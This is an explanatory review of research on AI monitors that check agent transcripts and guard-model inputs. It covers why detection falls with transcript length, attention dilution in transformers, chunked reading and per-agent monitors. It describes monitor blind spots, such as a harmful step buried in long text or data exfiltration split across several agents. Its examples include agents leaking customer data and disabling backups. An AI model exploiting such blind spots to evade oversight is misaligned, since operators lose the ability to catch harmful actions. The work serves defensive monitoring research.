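A rough estimate from the published figures suggests that premature alarms could account for the whole decline in the early intervention rate on longer transcripts. In the set that Felicia and colleagues used for the length comparison, the judge flagged 36.4% of the harmless transcripts, which averaged 12.7 steps. That is about 3.5% per step. Suppose that when the judge reached a violation without having raised a false alarm, it had a 55% chance of flagging it in time, whatever the transcript's length.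 (With 55%, the calculation matches the 62% of harmful transcripts that the judge flagged overall.) Its early intervention rate would then be about 0.87 on short transcripts, 0.73 on medium ones and 0.63 on long ones. These values are too high, partly because the calculation ignores late alarms, but they fall by 0.24, as much as the real ones did.

The results for the fixed patterns support the same explanation, since their rate nearly halved even though a list of text patterns has no capacity to use up. The judge also did worse when the violation came in the last quarter of a transcript (0.49) than in the first (0.68), as expected if harmless steps trigger the judge.

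Length may still matter. The same judge flagged only 5.6% of the harmless transcripts in a separate set of 216 built from other incidents. Premature alarms would be rare in that set, so a decline with length would be more informative, but the published breakdown by length covers only the first set. A transcript of 20 steps is also short compared with the hundreds of steps agents now take.

### Looking for the first mistake

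Real agent runs are longer, and researchers usually ask a harder question about them, namely at which step the run first went wrong. Rahman, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable*, had people mark the first mistake in runs of up to 200 steps, then asked six models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6, to find it. The highest accuracy was 26.8% on software engineering and 32.3% on general computer use, and accuracy fell as the runs got longer.

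Other studies mostly also find that accuracy falls as transcripts get longer. *DeFA* (2026) tested a method that traces which steps depend on which. Using GLM-5.2, the method found the faulty step in 45.8% of runs of 11 to 32 steps but only 17.2% of runs of 33 to 130, and the methods it was compared with did even worse. *TRAJDEBUG* (2026) reports a similar decline in the average accuracy of seven models. However, *Who Broke the System?* (2026), which used a small Qwen model, found no clear relationship between length and accuracy on one of its two datasets, although very long transcripts caused problems on the other.

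Finding the first mistake in a transcript gets harder as the transcript gets longer, even for a monitor that judges every step equally well. A random guess is right one time in 20 for a 20-step transcript and one time in 100 for a 100-step transcript. A monitor that reads the steps has to judge every step before the mistake correctly, because a false alarm on any of them makes its answer wrong. If it judges 95% of steps correctly, it finds a first mistake at step 4 about 81% of the time and one at step 11 about 57% of the time.

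In *AgentProcessBench* (2026), models' accuracy at judging individual steps fell by 4 to 13 points on the longest quarter of transcripts, and their accuracy at finding the first error fell by 11 to 22. Much of the larger drop may occur because small errors in judging steps compound over a long transcript. The smaller drop needs another explanation, which could be load, but could equally be that the longest runs came from the hardest tasks. Accuracy generally fell less for frontier models than for small ones.

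Failed runs also contain many errors. Annotators for *TRAJDEBUG* found 381 in 50 failed runs, almost eight per run, and models had to name the one critical error in each run. A model that names one of the other errors gets no credit, but an alarm at any of them might be good enough for someone who wants to stop an agent before it does damage.

### The same harmful passage in more text

To isolate the effect of length, an experimenter has to keep the anomaly the same and add harmless text around it. In *LongGuard*, Chen, Wu and Hu (2026) did this with guard models, small models that screen a chatbot's inputs and outputs. They placed a short harmful or harmless passage in ordinary Wikipedia text and varied the total length from about 250 words to about 32,000. On average, 15 guard configurations caught 50 percentage points fewer of the harmful passages at the greatest length.

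Because Chen and colleagues also tested harmless passages, their figures can be turned into d′, the measure of sensitivity. Here are four of the guards:

| Guard model | Harmful passages caught, short → long | False alarms, short → long | d′, short → long |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-SafeGuard-20B | 84% → 69% | 19% → 20% | 1.9 → 1.3 |
| PolyGuard-7B | 92% → 50% | 33% → 22% | 1.8 → 0.8 |
| Qwen3Guard-Gen-8B (strict setting) | 88% → 33% | 15% → 5% | 2.2 → 1.2 |
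| YuFeng-XGuard-8B | 83% → 32% | 11% → 5% | 2.2 → 1.1 |

The last three raised fewer false alarms on long texts, so a stricter criterion explains part of their decline. But d′ fell in all four, and roughly halved in those three. This pattern fits load theory's first prediction and is much clearer than any in the studies of agent transcripts.

Chen and colleagues conclude that detection falls in long texts mostly because the harmful passage becomes a smaller share of the text, and less because of length itself. In a control condition, they filled the long text with copies of the harmful passage instead of Wikipedia. Detection fell by 18 points, compared with 51 when the filler was harmless. The control isn't perfect, since 32,000 words of harmful text contain far more evidence than one passage does, and the extra evidence may hide some of the effect of length. The distinction has limited practical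 value for a monitor, because one wrong command always becomes a smaller share of the transcript as the agent keeps working.

Encyclopaedia articles are also an odd substitute for an agent's activity. However, the effect is not limited to Wikipedia text, since the average detection rate of six guards fell from 84% to 49% when Chen and colleagues used source code as the filler. The effect may still depend on the type of guard, because none of the 15 configurations used a model with more than 20 billion parameters, and the makers of such guards train them almost entirely on short texts. The losses also varied widely between guards. WildGuard-7B went from catching 86% of harmful passages to almost none, partly because it often stopped giving a readable answer.

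### Sessions of up to 64 turns

In *The Oversight Gap*, Xu (2026) tested how larger, general-purpose models monitor sessions of different lengths. In each session, a customer asks for a personal detail, such as a delivery address, and the assistant gives one. The monitor has to decide whether the assistant has leaked another customer's detail. Xu lengthened the session from 2 turns to as many as 64 by adding unrelated tool calls and results before and after the assistant's answer, which stayed in the middle.

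The leaked details were as plausible as the right ones, so no monitor could tell them apart from a single session. The monitors scored about 50%, the same as chance, at every transcript length. (The score averages the share of leaks blocked and the share of clean sessions approved.) Xu therefore also gave the monitors a second run of the same request, made after changing the other customer's data, and a rule to block the session if the two answers differed.

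With that help, five of the seven models stayed level or improved by up to nine points as sessions got longer. The other two, Mistral Small 3.2 and Qwen 2.5 72B, lost up to 39 points. They were nearly perfect on short sessions and barely better than chance on long ones, and their short-session scores did not predict the drop. The average across all seven models declined smoothly, but no individual model followed that pattern.

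This is good evidence that added activity alone can make some monitors fail without harming others. It is less clear whether the two that failed lost sensitivity to leaks or only adopted a stricter criterion for flagging them, because a monitor that approves everything scores 50% even if it can still tell leaks from clean sessions. The rule also specified exactly what to compare, so the test cannot show whether load has a greater effect on the detection of events nobody has specified in advance.

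The remaining five models were GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, Claude Sonnet 4, Llama 3.3 70B and a DeepSeek chat model. All seven are well behind the current leaders, which may handle 64 turns easily and fail only at much greater lengths, or not at all. Applying Chen and colleagues' design to current models and coding transcripts would show whether they do. The experimenter would take a transcript with one wrong deletion, add more and more harmless commands around it, and ask the model for a verdict on every command. Testing enough anomalies would be much easier than with human reviewers, since a model would need to read only 40 transcripts to test 40 anomalies per condition.

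### An address of "O+"

Length cannot explain all of the monitors' failures, because some of the worst came in very short sessions. In a separate test, Xu made the leaks obvious. A customer would ask for a delivery address and receive "O+", a blood group. A 20-line program that checks whether the answer is the right kind catches every such leak. Seven models averaged 58.9% on these two-line exchanges when told only to decide whether the session was safe to release.

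Xu then added a rule telling the models to check whether the value was the right kind for the field, and the average rose to 83.8%. The same rule made no difference in the version where leaks looked plausible, so it had not simply made the models guess better. Across the nine models in the wider test, Xu found no sign that more capable ones did better without the rule, although nine is too few to rule out a moderate advantage.

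The improvement resembles the effect of attentional set in people. But the models also learned from Xu's rule that a wrong value came from another customer's data and that the session should be blocked. Without the rule, some models may have noticed "O+" but taken it for a harmless mix-up. The models had room to give only a verdict, not reasons, so the results don't show whether the rule helped them notice the wrong value or understand what it meant.

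Either way, an open question was not enough here, although it was for Shin's second reader. A collapsed lung is clearly dangerous, but a blood group in an address field is alarming only to a reader who works out how it might have got there. A monitor for a coding agent probably needs instructions that name the foreseeable violations, plus an open question for the rest.

### Reading in pieces

If the length of transcripts is the problem, the simplest remedy is to split them up. Chen and colleagues divided each text into pieces of 64 to 512 words, had the guard judge each piece separately and rejected the whole text if any piece failed. This restored most of the lost detection. *Holistic Evaluation and Failure Diagnosis of AI Agents* (2026) takes a similar approach to agent transcripts, and its accuracy at locating errors was 82% on one benchmark and 86% on another with longer transcripts.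 Models that read each transcript whole reached 55% at best. Between 22% and 29% of the longer transcripts did not fit into those models' context, the amount of text a model can process at once. Anthropic's classifier, which judges one command at a time, also performed steadily over a session in which human testers got worse.

Reading a text in pieces causes more false alarms, for the same reason that a long harmless opening triggers StepShield's judge. A text of 32,000 words makes 64 pieces of about 500 words. If the monitor wrongly flags 1% of harmless pieces, it will flag 47% of such texts when they are harmless. Chen and colleagues still found a clear overall gain, but harmful passages were common in their tests. Where anomalies are rare, a monitor that reads in pieces has to be extremely accurate on each piece.

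Cutting a transcript into pieces also hides anomalies that no single piece contains. For *TrajAD*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built a collection of more than 60,000 transcripts, half of them with a planted anomaly. Some of the anomalies are ordinary errors, such as a call to the wrong tool. In others, every step looks reasonable by itself, but the agent loops, takes a pointless detour or continues after finishing the task. In one household example, it cleans the same object twice. A monitor can recognise the second cleaning as an anomaly only if it can still see the first.

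Four untrained models caught between 28% and 70% of the anomalies, but they pointed to the right step and described what was wrong there in only 3% to 9% of cases. Liu and colleagues required the description because models could score above 70% on the step number alone, often by guessing. After training on other transcripts from the collection, one of the four, a Qwen model with 4 billion parameters, caught 82% and located 54%. Liu and colleagues tested only small models, of 4 to 8 billion parameters, and did not vary the length of the transcripts. Still, training fixed much of the problem without making the model bigger, which suggests that models miss loops partly because they haven't learned to look for them.

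A monitor could read each command with a few of the preceding ones, as StepShield's judge did in its best setting. Five earlier steps are enough to show that the agent has just repeated a command, but not that the file it is publishing contains a password it copied there 300 commands earlier.

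## Many items in one context, and how transformer attention differs from human attention

A monitor can connect two commands that are hundreds of steps apart only if both are in its context, along with everything in between. It then has hundreds of commands to judge at once. Chen, Pilehvar and Camacho-Collados (2026), in *Understanding LLM Performance Degradation in Multi-Instance Processing*, tested how well models handle long lists of much easier items. (A different Chen led the *LongGuard* study of guard models.)

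### From 2 items to 2,000

Sixteen models did eight tasks, such as counting the positive film reviews in a list or adding up the answers to simple sums. The lists had between 2 and 2,000 items. The researchers first tested each item alone and kept only those that every model in a comparison group got right, so no item should have been difficult by itself.

Models got slightly worse as the lists grew to about 100 items. Above 200 items they all did noticeably worse, and at 2,000 their success rates were below 20%. GPT-5 had the highest average across all list lengths, at 82%, and Gemini 2.5 Flash the lowest, at 38%. Shuffling the items made little difference.

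A longer list also contains more text, so the researchers tested the effect of length separately by padding each item with irrelevant sentences such as "The grass is green." The average item grew from 136 tokens to 326, but success rates for a given number of items stayed about the same. The researchers also compared lists with equal numbers of items but different amounts of text, and again found no clear effect of length.

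The number of items therefore seems to matter more than the amount of text, at least in this range. But the padding was easy to ignore because it repeated the same few sentences and was labeled irrelevant. It also made the text only about twice as long, whereas the guard models' detection rate fell by 50 points when the text became 128 times as long. A monitor might therefore cope with twice as much routine output around each command but fail with a hundred times as much.

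### How much accuracy is lost per item?

The collapse looks worse than it is, because an answer counted as a success only if the total was exactly right. Suppose a model judges each item correctly 99.9% of the time, whatever the length of the list, and its errors are independent. The chance that it gets all n items right is 0.999ⁿ:

| Items in the list | Chance that all are right |
|---|---|
| 10 | 99% |
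| 100 | 90% |
| 200 | 82% |
| 500 | 61% |
| 1,000 | 37% |
| 2,000 | 14% |

This imaginary model never gets worse at judging an item, yet its success rate falls slowly at first and ends up below 20%, much like the real ones. (The match is only rough. Two opposite errors can cancel out and leave a count correct, while a mistake in adding up can spoil a list of correct judgments.)

To see how accuracy per item changed, Chen and colleagues had 12 of the models answer each item separately before giving the total. They report how many lists contained a wrong answer, and how many wrong answers such lists had on average. Multiplying these two figures and dividing by the average list length, about 358 items, gives a rough error rate. Here are six of the models:

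| Model | Lists with a wrong item | Wrong items per such list | Rough error rate per item |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax M2.5 | 8.2% | 5.8 | 0.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 13.4% | 5.5 | 0.2% |
| GPT-5 Nano | 11.2% | 10.3 | 0.3% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 21.0% | 49.5 | 2.9% |
| Llama 3.3 | 35.6% | 53.8 | 5.3% |
| Grok 4 Fast | 22.4% | 117.3 | 7.3% |

The estimated error rate per item averages about 2% across all 12 models. Most of this is a real decline, because the models had answered these items correctly one at a time, but it is far smaller than the fall in success rates suggests. The estimates are probably somewhat low because they count every item in an unreadable answer as correct, and nearly 30% of answers were unreadable at 2,000 items. But even if every answer for lists of 1,000 or more items had been unreadable, the true rates would be only about four times as high. The estimates also average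 over all list lengths, so they do not show how steeply accuracy fell on the longest lists.

Grok 4 Fast's errors were concentrated in a minority of its lists. Independent errors at a rate of 7% would put at least one error in almost every list of 50 or more items, but 78% of its lists had none. It may sometimes have lost its place in the list, for example by skipping one item and then giving each later item its neighbour's answer. A monitor that did this would flag the wrong commands.

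Models also rarely warned that a list was too long for them. In 171 of 4,620 runs, a model answered for only some of the items, and it suggested splitting the list into batches in only 27 of those runs. A simple program could catch such omissions in a monitor by checking that every command has a verdict.

However, a monitor can have a low error rate per item and still miss every anomaly. If one command in 500 is anomalous, a monitor that never flags anything is wrong about only 0.2% of them, the same as Gemini 2.5 Flash's estimated error rate. The list tasks mostly involved common categories such as positive reviews, so they don't show how often a model would miss a rare item in a long list.

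### How a transformer weights its input

Nearly all current language models are transformers. They combine information from different tokens using a method that is also called attention, though it works very differently from human attention.

The model represents each token as a long list of numbers. An attention head, one of many small units in each layer, calculates three shorter lists from that list. The query represents what information would be useful at that point in the text, the key represents what information the token offers, and the value is that information.

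To update a token, the head compares the token's query with the key of every token it can draw on. It multiplies the two lists number by number and adds up the results, which gives each of those tokens a score. A formula called softmax then turns the scores e₁ to e_N into weights:

wᵢ = exp(eᵢ) / (exp(e₁) + exp(e₂) + … + exp(e_N)).

Finally, the head multiplies each token's value by its weight and adds the results. The weights sum to 1, so a token can gain weight only if others lose it.

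Suppose one relevant token scores 5 above all the others, which have equal scores. In a context of N tokens, its attention weight is exp(5) / (exp(5) + N − 1), where exp(5) is about 148. With 100 tokens it gets about 60% of the weight, but with 10,000 it gets only 1.5%.

| Tokens in the context | Weight on the relevant token with a lead of 5 | Lead needed for half of the weight |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 60% | 4.6 |
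| 1,000 | 13% | 6.9 |
| 10,000 | 1.5% | 9.2 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.015% | 13.8 |

*On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) gives the rule behind the last column. A token needs a lead of about the natural logarithm of N to receive half of the attention weight, so the required lead grows by only about 2.3 for every tenfold increase in text.

*Softmax is not Enough (for Sharp Size Generalisation)* (Veličković, Perivolaropoulos and colleagues, 2024) proves that attention weights must eventually spread out in this way. If the highest and lowest scores among N tokens never differ by more than δ, no token's weight can exceed exp(δ)/N. The paper shows that such a δ exists for any standard transformer with a fixed vocabulary, however well it is trained.

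The proof doesn't establish how long a text must be for this to matter. Veličković and colleagues measured the gap in two small Google models, Gemma 2B and 7B, as they read about 4,000 tokens of code. It averaged 5.7 in one and 5.8 in the other, so a lead of 5 is realistic for an ordinary head. But the largest gaps were 14.8 and 32.7, and a token with a lead of 14.8 would keep at least half the weight in a text of up to about 2.6 million tokens. A few heads with large gaps could therefore find a wrong command in a very long transcript, if they give it the highest score.

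Similar commands can be a bigger problem than a large number of commands. If the relevant token's attention score is 12 higher than that of each of 9,999 others, it gets 94% of the weight. If 99 of those others score only 1 below it, its share drops to less than 3%, although the text is the same length. *Let's (not) just put things in Context* (2025) analyses such near ties, which could arise in a transcript full of paths that differ by a few characters. Long texts and near-identical items resemble the two ways of raising perceptual load, which are adding items and making the discrimination harder.

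A model can still detect an item that receives a small weight. The example describes one head at one moment, but a model has many layers, each with many heads. A head can learn to give larger scores, and later layers can strengthen a faint signal. The model may also have compared a command with its instructions while processing the command, so a later head only needs to pick up a clear sign that something is wrong. To find out whether spreading weights cause misses, researchers have to look inside a model while the misses occur.

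### When the weight spreads out

In *Can Language Models Actually Retrieve In-Context?*, Gollapudi, Gupta and colleagues (2026) trained a small model to find the document that answers a question. The model had 256 documents in its context during training and up to 10,000, or about a million tokens, during testing. As the number of documents grew, the right document's share of one layer's attention output fell from 0.91 to 0.01. On one set of questions, the model found the right document 96% of the time in the smallest collection and 0.2% of the time in the largest.

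The spread of weight accounts for only part of that fall. An ordinary search system, which compares the question with each document separately, also dropped from 96% to 20%, because a larger collection contains more documents that look right. When Gollapudi and colleagues increased the scores in line with the number of documents and restricted which documents some layers could attend to, their model also reached 20%. These changes closed nearly the whole gap between the two systems, which is good evidence that the spread of weight caused that gap.

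Individual attention heads still gave the right document the highest score more often than the model named it, so some failures occurred after a head had scored the right document highest. This is a little like a person registering something but not reporting it, except that researchers can check whether this happened in the model.

In *LongGuard*, Ziyang Chen and colleagues ran a similar check on six guard models. The harmful passage got a third to a fifth as much attention in the longest texts as in the shortest. The longest texts were 128 times as long, so the models were still picking the passage out strongly. When the researchers multiplied the attention that selected heads gave the passage by eight, detection rose by 6.4 percentage points. Doing the same in random heads did not help. Removing all the harmless text raised detection by about 22 points, so weak attention in the selected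 heads seems to explain less than a third of the loss in detection.

Several papers call this spreading "attention dilution", which is unrelated to the dilution that psychologists describe in letter searches. The simplest remedy is to multiply all scores by the logarithm of the text's length, but *AdaRoPE* (2026) argues that heads do different jobs and need different amounts of scaling. *Long-Context Generalization with Sparse Attention* (2025) replaces softmax with a formula that can give low-scoring tokens a weight of exactly zero. If ten tokens share the top score and the rest score low enough, each of the ten keeps a tenth of the weight however long the text gets. This could help a monitor that scores the wrong command highly, but if the command's score is too low, the head gets no information from it.

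### Searching crowded images

Images allow a more direct comparison between models and people, because both can search the same display. In *Human-Like Attention?*, Zhang, de Winter and colleagues (2026) had 1,250 people and three lightweight Google models look for a solid yellow square or cube among 4 to 256 objects.

When the target was the only yellow object, the models made errors on fewer than 5% of images, however many objects there were. When they had to combine features, such as colour and shape, their error rates reached 40 to 50% in some of the most crowded displays, about as bad as guessing. Searches that were hard for people also tended to be hard for the models, with a correlation of 0.82 between their error rates.

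The models often failed by giving the same answer almost every time. When the target differed from the other objects only in having no texture, they missed it on about half of the images with 256 objects but almost never reported a target that was absent. If their false-alarm rate was 1%, their sensitivity (d′) would still have been about 2.3, so a strict criterion for reporting a target may explain many of the misses. In another search, the models tended to report a target whether or not there was one. Zhang and colleagues averaged the three models' results, so a single model might look quite different.

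People also used a shortcut that the models did not. The task was to find a yellow square among yellow circles and blue squares. When blue circles replaced some of each, the search became easier for people, but the models made more errors. People could ignore everything blue, which left fewer yellow objects to check.

Better models have largely overcome the problem in smaller displays. In *Do vision-language models search like humans?*, Wick (2026) asked models whether a display contained a red T among red Ls and black Ts. With 32 letters, the most Wick tested, GPT-4o and o4-mini were close to chance, at 50% and 54%, but Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, which newer models have since replaced, both scored 98%. These scores do not show how the models would do with 256 objects.

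Opus 4.8 still did poorly on one kind of search. When asked whether there was a tilted bar in displays that contained only vertical ones, it was right 51 times out of 100, because it often reported a tilted bar that was not there. GPT-5.5 made no errors on these displays. It also wrote more reasoning before answering, while Opus 4.8, which could vary how much it reasoned, wrote almost none. A model can therefore have a good average score on crowded images and still fail on a particular kind of search.

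Both models counted up to four Ts almost perfectly, and finding one did not seem to make them miss the others. People often miss further targets after finding the first, as when a radiologist finds one abnormality and misses a second. The comparison is slightly unfair, since a request to count Ts suggests that there may be several. If this difference holds for transcripts, an AI monitor would be less likely than a human to miss a wrong deletion because of a conspicuous test failure.

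### Human and transformer attention compared

In load theory, people have a fixed amount of processing to share out, but a transformer does more processing as the text gets longer. Each added token gets its own calculations in every layer, and *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (2026) notes that the time softmax attention takes grows with the square of the text's length. The total attention weight in each head, however, always equals 1. Load theory also implies that extra items do no harm below some threshold, whereas a token's weight begins to fall with the first token added.

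Psychologists still argue about how much people process what they ignore. A transformer processes every token in its context, including those that have almost no influence on the answer, so in this respect it is closer to late selection. It also has something like Lavie's spillover, because attention weights must sum to 1 and any weight not given to relevant tokens must go elsewhere. Models often put this spare weight on a token that carries little information, such as the first one in the text, rather than on a potential distraction. Gollapudi and colleagues note that OpenAI's gpt-oss models have a built-in mechanism for absorbing it.

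People tire during a long watch, but a model's parameters do not change as it reads. If each transcript starts in a fresh context, the model should be as accurate on the five-hundredth as on the first. A monitor that keeps every transcript in one context may get worse through the day. This could look like a vigilance decrement, but it would be helped by clearing the context rather than by a rest.

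A model can reread its context if it reasons before answering, because each new token it writes has its own queries and can draw on the whole text again. The three Google models had to answer in a single pass, so they could not reread. People in Zhang and colleagues' study took longer to answer when there was no target, presumably because they kept checking. In Wick's study, GPT-5.5 wrote more when the letters were harder to search. Unlike people's effort, its effort rose faster with the number of letters when there was a target than when there was none. *Let's (not) just put things in Context* also argues that extra reasoning helps little with near ties unless some step of it gives the relevant passage substantial weight.

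Instructions direct both human and transformer attention. *Emergent Goal-Directed Attention in Large Vision-Language Models* (2026) found that maps of what people and models prioritised in images were more alike when both had the same goal. *Attention Alignment Between Humans and Vision-Language Models* (Christian, Haputhanthri and colleagues, 2026) compared the eye movements of 49 people with the attention of small models that the researchers had trained to write captions. When a transformer wrote the caption, the agreement between model and human attention was 47 to 74% of the agreement between one person and another. These models' attention changed more between two tasks than people's gaze did, but the researchers had trained the models further for the second task, so the change was not due to instructions alone.

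The position of an instruction affects a model in a way that has no close human equivalent. In the transformers behind chatbots and coding agents, each token can draw only on those before it. Instructions placed before a transcript can therefore affect how the model processes every command in it, while instructions placed after it can affect only how the model uses the results of that processing. For this reason, a monitor should probably get its list of forbidden actions before the transcript. Gollapudi and colleagues mention that putting the question before the documents improved retrieval, although they didn't use this order because they wanted to save computation.

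Unlike a developer, a model can also be copied, so a company can run five copies that each watch one agent in a separate context.

### One monitor for each agent

Suppose five agents each produce a transcript of 2,000 tokens. A monitor that reads all five has 10,000 tokens in its context, and a token whose attention score is 5 higher than every other token's gets 1.5% of the weight in a head. If a separate monitor reads each transcript, its context has 2,000 tokens and the same token gets 6.9%. Separate monitors also prevent one agent's activity from drawing weight away from another's. Together they need about a fifth of the computation for softmax attention, because that computation grows with the square of the context length.

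Splitting commands across separate contexts improves the odds of judging them all correctly only if the shorter contexts make each judgment more accurate. If accuracy stays at 99.9% per command, one monitor judges 1,000 commands without an error 37% of the time, and so do five monitors together judging 200 each. The benefit might be small for the models with few wrong items per list.

Copies of the same model are also likely to make the same mistakes, especially if they all have the same narrow instructions. Asking one copy an open question, such as whether anything looks harmful, would add more protection than adding a sixth copy with the original instructions.

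The main drawback of separate monitors is that a monitor that reads only one agent's transcript can't detect a pattern across agents. Each of the five agents might send 200 customer records to the same outside address, when the limit is 500. Or one agent might switch off backups before a planned migration, while another deletes an old database on the assumption that it is backed up. Each transcript looks acceptable by itself, so even a perfect monitor would approve it.

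A second level of monitoring could cover some of this. Each monitor would record which files its agent changed, where it sent data and which safeguards it switched off, and another monitor would compare the records. An ordinary program could do part of the comparison, such as adding up the data sent to each address, without any competition for attention. But somebody has to decide in advance what goes into the records. If the records leave out backups, the second monitor will see that an agent deleted an old database but not that no copy remained.
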